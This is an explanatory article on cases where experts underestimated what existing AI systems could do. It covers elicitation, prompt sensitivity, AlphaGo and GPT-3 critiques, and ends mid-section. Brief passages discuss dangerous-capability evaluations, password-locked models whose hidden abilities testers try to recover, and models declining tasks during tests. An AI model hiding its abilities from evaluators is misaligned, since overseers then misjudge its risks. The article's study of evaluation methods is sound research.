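# When experts underestimated what existing AI systems could already do

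## What counts as underestimating a system that already exists

Experts underestimate an existing AI system when they judge that it cannot do something it can already do. Researchers, forecasters and government officials have all made this mistake about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The documented cases run from 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, to late 2026. A forecast that no machine will pass a certain exam before 2030 doesn't count, even if it turns out wrong, because it is about programs that nobody has built yet. A claim that GPT-3 cannot solve a certain puzzle does count if it is wrong, since other people can test GPT-3. Companies and governments rely on claims about what existing models can do when they decide whether a model is safe to release, so an underestimate can cause them to miss a dangerous ability.

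Showing that an expert underestimated an existing system is hard because a language model's performance depends on how people use it.

### How people use a language model

Given a text prompt, a language model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Software draws one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the particular sample a user sees. The same question can get different answers, so a model that gives one bad answer may still give good ones on most other draws.

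Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Users can change the set-up around the weights. They can put a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) or get the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer (step-by-step or chain-of-thought prompting). Programmers can build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or a work loop, and feeds the result of each action back into the next prompt. The configuration is the full set-up: the model version, prompt, tools, reasoning setting and number of attempts.

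A model's score can change a lot depending on how it is configured and how people work with it. On FreshQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-4 was 32.6 to 49.0% more accurate when its prompt included retrieved documents, according to figures that Lin cites. In a 2024 randomised trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than that control group. A later trial used the same cases but had the doctor and the model assess each case separately before the model wrote a synthesis. The doctors' accuracy was 82 to 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

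More elaborate prompting does not always help. *Caliper* (2026) studies whether language models reason about causes or rely on familiar wording. On one version of its questions, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 63.2% when the prompt asked for a direct answer, 16.8% with a step-by-step prompt about causation, and 68.0% with another structured method. Under the step-by-step prompt, 70.1% of the model's outputs were invalid as answers, which probably accounts for most of the drop. A reader who saw only the 16.8% score would think the model could barely do the task.

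Even the form of the answer can reverse a finding. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first found that extra training lowered its models' scores on commonsense questions by 3.0 percentage points, with a loss in all twelve trained versions. It withdrew that claim after the same 300 questions, asked again with letter-only answers, showed a gain of 1.7 points. But on logic questions, the letter-only format lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Instructions about length can have a similar effect. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), large models did worse than small ones on 7.7% of the benchmark problems under standard prompts, but better when told to be brief.

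### Capability, performance and elicitation

Psychologists and linguists met this problem long before language models existed. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the difference with infants. A baby with poor motor control will drop its favourite toys whatever it knows about gravity, so dropping them doesn't show that it is unaware that unsupported objects fall. When infants only had to watch, they stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, as though surprised.

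*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies the distinction to machines. In one of its examples, a tester shows a model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asks which is better English, 1 or 2. The tester could instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank tried both methods and found that the direct comparison often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar requires more than tracking grammar, so a model can track grammar and still fail to answer correctly. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the habit of reading every failure as a missing ability.

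Below, a capability is what a system can do when used in some realistic way, and performance is what it did in one test. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a similar definition of capability in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They hold that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The scare quotes are theirs, and they devote much of the paper to defining the word in a way that fits a machine.

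The word "some" in the definition is open to dispute. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if the model's average score over a range of similar questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. By that standard, a model that succeeds with one prompt in fifty lacks the capability. The average is a sensible measure for a hospital buying a dependable tool, but the wrong one for someone asking whether a model could help a criminal, because a persistent criminal will keep using the prompt that works. A compromise is to require only one realistic configuration, but to require that the model succeed reliably in it over many questions of the same type. A single success proves little, just as one failed item is, in the words of *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), "an observation rather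 than a diagnosis".

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform its best on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods: prompts that break a task into parts, tools such as a command line, picking the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. The institute says the gains can match those from using five to twenty times more computing power in training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's recorded test performance and what the same model achieves with better elicitation. If a model scores 20% on bare questions and 60% with a code interpreter and three attempts, the gap is 40 points, and the 20% reflects the bare set-up more than the model. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a published claim about what a model can do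 amounts to a claim about a test configuration if it doesn't explain how the testers elicited the performance.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. In practice, the line between eliciting an ability and teaching it is blurry. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wants evaluators to measure what a model could do with a plausible amount of post-training enhancement. This means any improvement made after the main training, including cheap further training (fine-tuning). According to a second METR report (2024), the developer or outsiders who have stolen the weights might make such improvements after a test.

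METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. A "spurious" failure has little to do with ability. For example, the agent software might accidentally cut off the task instructions, or the model might decline on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. METR advises evaluators to fix such failures and rerun the task, or even count the run as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. METR says these categories are informed guesses that it has not confirmed by experiment, but they still give a workable rule. Fixing a bug or giving a general hint about how the tools work counts as elicitation, but putting the solution in the prompt does not, because the person who wrote the prompt has then done the task.

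### Three conditions

A case counts as underestimation only if someone stated on record, on a known date, that a system could not do a given task or could not do it well enough to matter. The system must have existed on that date, and someone must later have shown that same system doing the task.

What would refute a claim depends on its wording. Success with tools does not refute "GPT-4 cannot do this without tools", but "AI cannot do this" covers every system available at the time, so a success by any one of them refutes it. *Caliper* explicitly limits its negative claim to standard testing without examples in the prompt, and leaves open what fine-tuning or richer elicitation might achieve. Better results from a richer set-up would not make that claim false, though they might refute a version quoted without the restriction.

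Evidence for the third condition varies in quality. The best is a same-model comparison, in which testers run one unchanged model in two configurations. Since the weights are identical, any difference beyond chance comes from the test. A success by a close successor, such as an update a few weeks later, is suggestive but weaker, because the developer may have added the disputed ability or trained the update on the test questions after the critic published them. Fine-tuning raises the same doubt, though less so when the training was brief and unrelated to the task. A success by a new model may show that a forecast was too cautious, but it is not evidence of what the old model could do.

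An expert can meet all three conditions without having been careless. Hardly anyone can try every configuration, and *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that testers have sometimes drawn out hidden capabilities long after a model's release. Whether a given claim was reasonable depends on how much evidence the failure behind it provided.

### What a failed test is worth

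A model's success is stronger evidence of what it can do than its failure is of what it can't. Solving a hard problem that it cannot have memorised shows that it has the ability, whereas a failure may come from either a lack of ability or a poor test. The writer Gwern Branwen wrote of GPT-3 that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how large the difference is.

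Suppose a tester thinks it 50% likely that a model is capable of some task, and that an incapable model would always fail. The test is weak: one bare prompt, no examples, no tools. Even a capable model would fail it 80% of the time. The model fails. The probability that it is capable is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 44%.

The tester has learned almost nothing. Now take a strong test, with good prompts, tools and many attempts, which a capable model would fail only 10% of the time. After a failure the figure is

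(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%.

A pass is informative even on the weak test. If a capable model passes 20% of the time and an incapable one passes by luck 2% of the time, one pass raises the probability that the model is capable from 50% to 0.2 / 0.22, or about 91%.

In principle, a tester could make up for a weak test by repeating it. Ten independent failures on the weak test leave a probability of about 10% that the system has the ability, nearly as low as after one failure on the strong test. But the failures are rarely independent. If the tester uses the same badly formatted prompt all ten times, the later failures add little evidence to the first.

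A failed test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if a capable model would rarely fail it, and testers usually do not know how often that would happen. METR suggests that one way to find out is to try the procedure on a "password-locked" model, whose trainers have hidden a known ability behind a password. If testers cannot recover an ability they know is there, their failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that it is absent.

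Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but no upper bounds. This is right about proof, since 9% is not zero, but it would be too strong as a claim about evidence. Firestone's second example is the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him sign language. He picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because the researchers had removed the obvious obstacle, his failure was a good reason to think he lacked the ability. Whether a remaining 9% is low enough depends on the consequences of being wrong.

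### A borderline case: AlphaGo

Lee Sedol's prediction about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a well-known expert misjudgment of an AI system and a good test of these conditions. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. On 22 February 2016 Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, predicted that he would beat it 5–0 or 4–1 in their March match. *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (Youkyung Lee, 2016) reported that he judged the program slightly weaker than himself from the October games and thought it had not had enough time to improve. He lost 4–1 (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). VentureBeat quoted him as saying after his third defeat that he had "misjudged the capabilities of AlphaGo".

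The claim is dated, the expert was better placed than almost anyone to make it, and a public demonstration followed within weeks. But he had judged an earlier version of the program. On the eve of the match, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said his team had improved AlphaGo since October, chiefly through better algorithms (The Korea Times, 2016). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), published the following year, treats the two programs as separate versions, AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee. Their design was similar in most respects, but DeepMind had enlarged the neural networks, trained them for longer, and used better-quality games to retrain the network that evaluates positions, in several rounds.

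The effect on playing strength was large. Silver and colleagues rate AlphaGo Fan at 3,144 and AlphaGo Lee at 3,739 on the Elo scale. By the usual Elo formula, that 595-point lead gives AlphaGo Lee about a 97% chance of winning a game. David Silver also said in 2017 that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, a substantial head start. Andy Okun, who reported the remark from a Go summit in China, also reported Silver's caveat that such handicaps between programs may not carry over to human players.

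Given these ratings, Lee Sedol may even have read the October games correctly. Five games are far too few to rate anyone, but taken at face value, his 4–1 defeat puts him some 240 points below the March version and therefore about 350 points above the October one. He never played AlphaGo Fan, so this remains untested. His clearer error was about the pace of progress, because he thought four or five months were too short for much improvement.

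The case fails the third condition because his evidence-based claim concerned AlphaGo Fan, while the demonstration came from AlphaGo Lee, which was too much of an improvement to count as a close successor. One could object that he was predicting the result of a match to be played in March, and that DeepMind may already have had the stronger version running when he spoke. If so, he did underestimate a system that existed, but he had never seen its games.

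## 2020–2022: GPT-3's failures and the prompts that reversed them

From 2020 to 2022, critics repeatedly published examples of tasks GPT-3 had failed, and other people then got it to succeed at them with a different prompt. Unlike Lee Sedol, who had not seen the version of AlphaGo he was about to play, these critics could test the model they were judging, and so could anyone who disagreed with them.

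### What OpenAI reported

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and tested it on more than two dozen benchmarks without retraining it for any of them. They compared prompts that held only an instruction (zero-shot), one solved example (one-shot), or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Examples often helped. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. In translation from Romanian to English, one example raised its score from 19.9 to 38.6 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. One sentence pair is too little to teach a model Romanian, so the example must mostly have shown GPT-3 what kind of text to produce.

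GPT-3 stayed near chance on some tasks. Word in Context (WiC) asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "admit" in "The French doors admit onto the yard" and "He admitted his errors". GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples, where guessing gives 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings, but none worked well. ANLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 33%, the same as guessing, and the full model did somewhat better on the last of the three rounds. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two pieces of text, at least with this kind of prompt.

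People tended to forget that qualification. Brockman (2023), in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do…*, says people had come to think that Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, could not do the task at all. Brockman, an engineer at the writing-software company HyperWrite, gave the original model ten examples, each explaining what the word meant in both sentences and then stating whether the meanings matched. The model scored 60% with this prompt, and 57% and 55% with two other layouts of the same material.

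The reversal is real but small, since the ability that the 2020 prompts hid was weak. A system that knew one answer in five and guessed the rest would also score 60%. BERT-Large, a much smaller model that researchers had retrained for the task, scored 69.6%. Gwern wrote that better prompting could lift GPT-3 above 70% on WiC, but none of the four versions that Brockman tested reached that score. The best, a later one, scored 69%, and Brockman warns that OpenAI may have trained the later versions on the test questions.

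### Marcus and Davis's tests

The best-known early criticism came from Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran their prompts. Marcus and Davis published six failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, 22 August 2020).

Most of the prompts were unfinished stories, with no instructions or solved examples. In one, you pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw. In a third, a lawyer's trousers are stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns correlations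 between words "and nothing more", and that its output can never really be trusted.

They also published all 157 test runs in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* and openly explained how they chose them. They had first tried their questions on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it answered sensibly. They graded 71 of the published runs as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They rightly call these totals "essentially meaningless", because they had selected the questions for difficulty. So the six printed failures show that GPT-3 could go badly wrong, but not how often it did.

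The full list also shows how much the sampling settings mattered. Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt twice, once at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable next word, and once at 0.7, where it sometimes draws less probable words. Among the first 45 runs on the list, Marcus and Davis graded 14 of the 23 at temperature zero as successes, but only 2 of the 22 at 0.7. The gap is wide, though the exact ratio means little because many of these runs are near-duplicates.

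For at least two of the six failures printed in Marcus and Davis's article, GPT-3 had also given an acceptable answer to the same prompt at a different sampling setting. The dining-table story failed at temperature zero, but at the looser setting GPT-3 said you would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis graded as a success. In another story, somebody stirs lemonade with a cigarette. The article printed a continuation that drifted to the Cremation Association of North America, but at temperature zero GPT-3 had written that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which they also graded as a success. The article linked to the full list but did not mention these successes.

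The grape juice failure was more robust, because GPT-3 got the story wrong at both settings. Marcus and Davis themselves supplied a prompt that reversed it. In that prompt, they explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, told the same story, and offered the answers "dangerous" and "safe". GPT-3 chose "safe", but this is weak evidence of knowledge because a random guess would be right half the time.

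Other runs suggest that the story led GPT-3 to predict a poisoning whatever the liquid was. When bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant replaced the grape juice, GPT-3 at temperature zero wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital. Marcus and Davis graded those runs as successes. But a model that predicted poisoning in any such story would have passed those three tests and failed the grape juice one, even if it had learned nothing about the liquids. A human reader might also expect a poisoning, because storytellers usually have a reason for mentioning a blocked nose. The original prompt was therefore a poor test of what GPT-3 had learned about the liquids, whether it passed or failed.

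Marcus and Davis anticipated that people would reword their prompts, and replied that "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wording will give the right answer. This was sound advice for users in 2020, because someone who needs to know whether a drink is safe can't try several prompts and pick the correct answer without already knowing it. But unreliability doesn't establish their stronger claim that GPT-3 has "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world. They would have needed failures that persisted under good prompts and suitable settings to establish that, and their own list contained successes.

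### Gwern's maxim and the nonsense questions

On 17 July 2020, five weeks before the article appeared, Gwern posted on Twitter that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Gwern based this on experience, having nearly always found a prompt and settings that eventually worked when GPT-3 seemed to fail at something. In a longer essay, Gwern compares testing a model with a bad prompt to giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes the examiner. Gwern asks critics to check their prompt and sampling settings, look at where an answer goes wrong, and try several strategies before declaring a task impossible.

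It also objects to the use of AI Dungeon as a filter. The game used a model fine-tuned on adventure stories, cut off and altered text behind the scenes, and gave users little control over sampling. Gwern notes that when Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 itself the questions that had failed in the game, it solved about half of them, which fits the 71 successes in 157 runs.

Taken literally, the maxim would rule out any evidence that a model lacks an ability, but Gwern did not apply it that strictly. One of his tests was parity, which asks whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. He looked at the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to the two possible replies, rather than at the answers it gave. They stayed almost exactly equal however many solved examples he added, and he took this as a sign that the model was learning nothing from them. An even split after many examples is much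 better evidence that an ability is missing than a wrong answer, which a model can give even when it nearly chose the right one, but it still covers only one way of posing the task.

The best-known illustration of the maxim began with Kevin Lacker's blog post *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. Lacker found that GPT-3 answered simple factual questions well but also gave straight answers to absurd ones. When he asked how many eyes the sun has, it answered that the sun has one. Lacker wrote that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to say that a question was nonsense. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied on Twitter that the prompt had never told the model it could. He added an introduction saying that a brilliant AI answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples, and GPT-3 began to reject nonsense questions.

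Cammarata admitted that he might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti tested the idea more thoroughly in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. He wrote a prompt with thirteen solved examples, five of them nonsense, set the temperature to zero and asked GPT-3 roughly fifty new questions. It flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions, including "How much does red weigh?" and "What is the capital of Ninety?", but missed one about the volume of a square. It correctly accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions. Five of the seven errors were on questions nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra ate on the morning she met Caesar.

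Sabeti's score is slightly too high because he fixed the prompt during the test. GPT-3 at first called "How does a computer hard drive work?" nonsense. He noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones, asked again and counted the new answer. Other errors had a similar cause. After an example about where rocks learn to play the piano, GPT-3 rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?", and after one involving rainbows and Hawaii, it rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" The model was partly matching surface features of the examples. But that can't explain most of its successes. Many of the nonsense questions it caught looked nothing like the examples, and it correctly answered sensible questions that did resemble them, such as how many eyes a spider has.

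GPT-3 did not object to nonsense when given Lacker's prompt, but that same summer other people got it to object by using a longer prompt. Two years later, a more famous critic made nearly the same claim as Lacker.

### The 2022 exchange

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) was part of a public argument in June 2022 about what language models could do. It describes email exchanges in which Pinker, Davis, Marcus and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

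In The Economist that month, Hofstadter published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, which printed nine questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 replied October 2016. It said that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a violin breaks into four parts if you drop a jelly bean on it. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He accepted that some future combination of networks might learn to recognise absurd questions, which implies that GPT-3 could not. The article did not include the prompt text, if any, that came before the questions.

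A user called "rictic" replied on the forum LessWrong with a version of Cammarata's prompt. The prompt, which Willison quotes in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*, instructed GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions and to answer the rest. Rictic flipped a coin before each question to decide whether it would be real or nonsense, made only one attempt, and posted it in full. GPT-3 reliably distinguished the real questions from the nonsense ones.

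Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was only distinguishing ordinary questions from unusual ones, and he posted his own test on 19 June (Davis 2022). He pointed out that "yo be real" is also a natural reply to a meaningful question that nobody could be expected to answer. His prompt therefore offered three options: the answer, "I don't know" for meaningful questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense. He included one example of each in the prompt and reported every question he asked.

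GPT-3 rejected some meaningful questions as nonsense, as Davis had predicted, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also answered "I don't know" to easy questions, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. When it did give an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. But it also drew some fine distinctions, answering that it did not know the name of the prophet Amos's mother and replying "yo be real" when asked the name of his pet lobster. Davis concluded that GPT-3 was doing better than chance on a very small sample, but was "certainly not reliable".

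His result probably depended on his examples too. His example of a question to answer with "I don't know" asked for the name of Abraham Lincoln's barber, and Sabeti's test had shown how readily GPT-3 copied features of the examples it was given. Three examples may not have been enough to distinguish questions with unknown answers from nonsensical ones. That is a reason to doubt the exact error rate, but not to think GPT-3 was as reliable as rictic's transcript suggested.

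Another objection to rictic's method is that announcing nonsense makes it easier to spot. Suppose that only one question in 10,000 in ordinary text is nonsense. To be 80% confident that a question is nonsense, a reader needs a clue that is about 40,000 times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. If the prompt has led the reader to expect nonsense a third of the time, a clue that is 8 times as likely is enough. A crude clue might then do, such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing in the same question. On this view, someone who really understood bridges and Egypt would have objected to Hofstadter's question without any warning.

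Rictic's test was easier than Hofstadter's, as the objection says, but Hofstadter's measured more than understanding. GPT-3 continues text, and in most published lists of questions and answers every question gets an answer, so an answer is a likely continuation even when the question is nonsense. If Hofstadter and Bender asked their questions in a single session, each invented answer would also have made the next one more likely. A better test, which neither rictic nor Davis ran, would have told the model that nonsense was allowed but rare, and then asked several hundred questions, including many odd but sensible ones.

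A month later, Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, asked GPT-3 two of Hofstadter's questions twice, each time after a different introduction (*Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test*, 2022). He first introduced the speaker only as a highly intelligent question-answering bot. GPT-3 gave a record time of 10 hours and 33 minutes for walking across the English Channel, and answered that the Golden Gate Bridge had crossed Egypt for the second time in 1978. He then added a sentence to the introduction, stating that the bot replies "Nonsense" to nonsense. GPT-3 replied "Nonsense" to both questions and still correctly placed the 1992 Olympics in Barcelona.

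Two questions are a small sample, and the one about the Channel is debatable because a man walked nearly the whole length of the Channel Tunnel in 2015. A third introduction asked GPT-3 to explain its objections, and it called "How tall is an ant?" nonsense because ants come in different sizes. That looks like the confusion Davis had found, although this introduction had also told GPT-3 to reject questions with "no clear answer".

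Sejnowski's comparison also helps test another explanation for GPT-3's improving answers, that OpenAI was correcting them by hand. In March 2022 the economist Gary Smith reported that GPT-3 had given silly answers to his questions and then, suddenly, sensible ones. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) quotes an exchange in which it told him that walking downstairs backwards with his eyes closed was safe. Smith suspected that the improvement came from the forty or so contractors whom OpenAI employed, as Mind Matters (2022) put it, to "clean up" nonsense. If OpenAI was training its models on the critics' published questions, a later success would be weak evidence about the model the critics had tested. OpenAI did release several versions of GPT-3, so this is a reasonable worry about any comparison made months apart. But it can't explain Sejnowski's result. GPT-3 still invented answers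 to Hofstadter's questions when the prompt did not mention nonsense, so nobody had patched them.

Hofstadter showed that GPT-3, by default, would invent facts without warning, which mattered to anyone who relied on it. But the replies to him refuted the general claim that it could not recognise absurdity, since adding one sentence to the prompt made it object to some of his questions. Davis showed that this ability was inconsistent and hard to separate from a tendency to reject unusual questions. With a good prompt, then, GPT-3 could identify blatant nonsense fairly reliably, but not subtler nonsense. Hofstadter later changed his mind about networks like GPT-3. In an interview discussed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and that this "just shows that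 I'm naive".

### How much a prompt can change a score

These disputes turned on a few dozen questions at most. In 2021 several groups measured the effect of prompts on a larger scale.

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) studied prompts without solved examples. According to Gwern, it found that OpenAI's paper (Brown and colleagues) had substantially underestimated how well GPT-3 translates French into English. A prompt with only the label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it beat OpenAI's own prompt with ten examples. Gwern attributes this to GPT-3 treating the ten examples as a story to continue. OpenAI's paper had reported a BLEU score of 21.2 for this task without examples and 39.2 with them. Some of that difference, which looked like the benefit of learning from examples, may have come from poor wording in the prompt without examples.

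Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) that the choice of examples in a prompt, their format and even their order could move GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best known results. They traced this instability to the model's bias towards certain answers, such as those that appear near the end of the prompt or are common in the training data.

The researchers measured the bias and corrected for it. They kept the examples but replaced the question with a meaningless input such as "N/A", and recorded the probability of each answer. Suppose the model assigns 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative" for this empty input. For a real film review, it then assigns 0.6 to "positive" and 0.4 to "negative", so its uncorrected answer is "positive". Dividing each figure by its value for the empty input gives about 0.86 for "positive" and 1.33 for "negative", so the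 corrected answer is "negative". The review had shifted the model towards "negative", but not enough to overcome the bias. This correction raised the accuracy of GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points and made it vary less between prompts. The correction didn't change the models' weights or give them any new information about the task, so they must already have had the information behind the extra correct answers.

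Other researchers drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same instability. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued that earlier work had exaggerated what models can do with a few examples. Researchers claimed to use only a handful, but often chose their prompts by testing them on many more solved questions. Brown and colleagues, for instance, had tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to raise GPT-3's accuracy on a separate validation set, which would have been impossible with only five solved examples.

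Perez and colleagues measured how much this mattered, using nine models and a benchmark of simple facts, such as where Dante was born. For each of 41 types of fact, they had about a dozen candidate prompts and five solved examples. In one of their two selection methods, they put four examples in the prompt, checked how much probability the model assigned to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeated this with each example as the test. They picked the prompt with the best overall result. Prompts chosen by this method or the other, similar one scored 5 to 7 points below the best available prompt on average. With the largest GPT-3, the first method picked the best prompt only 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. About one time in twenty, it picked a prompt that did about 40% worse than the average one.

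This measures the problem Marcus and Davis complained about, that users can't know in advance which wording will work. It does not show that GPT-3 lacked the abilities that better prompts brought out. Perez and colleagues asked what a person with five examples can expect from a model. That is the right question for someone in that position, and earlier papers did overestimate what GPT-3 could do for them. For anyone who can test prompts on hundreds of solved examples, the score with the best prompt is the better guide to what GPT-3 can do, provided it holds up on new questions.

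Even the best prompt may miss some of what a model has stored. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) compared the facts that three openly available models expressed with the facts they encoded internally. For each question, it measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one, first using the probabilities the model assigned to the answers, and then using a small classifier trained to read the model's internal activity. The classifier did better, by 40% on average in relative terms. For some questions it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. An ordinary user can't get at such a fact, so it hardly counts as something the model can do in a chat window. But someone who has the weights could read it out or train the model to say it, even though 1,000 attempts had failed to reveal it.

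## 2020–2022: Step-by-step prompting and the arithmetic GPT-3 was thought to lack

Arithmetic was one of GPT-3's clearest weaknesses in the paper OpenAI published in May 2020. Brown and colleagues found that, with solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error and got 80.4% of three-digit additions right. But it seemed able to do only single steps, not to combine them. It solved only 29.2% of two-digit multiplications and 21.3% of problems like 6 + (4 × 8), which involve two operations on single digits.

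Much of this weakness came from asking for the answer straight away. GPT-3 and similar models solved far more problems when they wrote out the intermediate steps first. Players of a computer game noticed the improvement about two months after OpenAI's paper appeared, and researchers measured it on standard benchmarks in 2022.

### The players of AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon, the text adventure game that Marcus and Davis used to screen their questions, offered a version of GPT-3 under the name Dragon. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), players found in July 2020 that Dragon failed most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication, but could solve them in a fictional dialogue where a character worked through the problem step by step. The best-known character was Holo, from a Japanese animated series. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists a thread about her on the forum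 4chan, another 4chan example with a character from the game Katawa Shoujo, and two posts by a user called kleptid dated 17 July 2020.

On 2 August, Nick Walton of AI Dungeon, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), warned people against using the game to judge GPT-3. He mentioned the fine-tuning that Gwern also objected to, and explained that the first reply to any custom prompt came from the older GPT-2. These are good reasons to distrust failures in AI Dungeon, but weaker reasons to doubt the players' successes. Training on adventure stories is unlikely to have taught the model multiplication, so if Holo got a problem right, GPT-3 could probably do it too. The screenshots don't show how often she got one wrong, because players could ask for a new reply and tended to share the best ones.

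*You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (Robertson, 2020) gives a more detailed account. Robertson wanted the game's model to add up a list of numbers by repeatedly taking the first number off the list and adding it to a running total. After some coaching, the model proposed a way to do this. Robertson then used two separate conversations, one to pick out the first number and one to keep the total. The model struggled with larger additions, and the full run needed two retries where it had given no answer.

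One reader of the post pasted in the same opening question and got a muddled reply, and Robertson suggested that this reader had given up too soon. Another said the demonstrations most likely to spread would be those where it is hardest to see how much the human contributes through the prompt. That reader thought there was only a little of this in Robertson's case, but it is a fair worry about all the 2020 examples, because someone who breaks a problem into steps for the model has solved part of it.

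The company behind the game had noticed a similar effect on questions about language. In *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities*, Latitude (2021) says that one of its researchers looked in summer 2020 at Word in Context and ANLI, two of the tests on which GPT-3 had scored close to chance. In each solved example, the researcher added a line between the question and the answer to explain the answer. GPT-3 then wrote its own reason before answering, and its performance rose above chance. The post gives no scores, but Brockman's prompt for Word in Context worked in the same way.

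Formatting also accounted for some of GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic. The model reads text in fragments of varying length, which may split a long number in irregular places. Gwern's essay *GPT 3* reports that the model's arithmetic "improves enormously" when the numbers contain commas.

### Google's measurements

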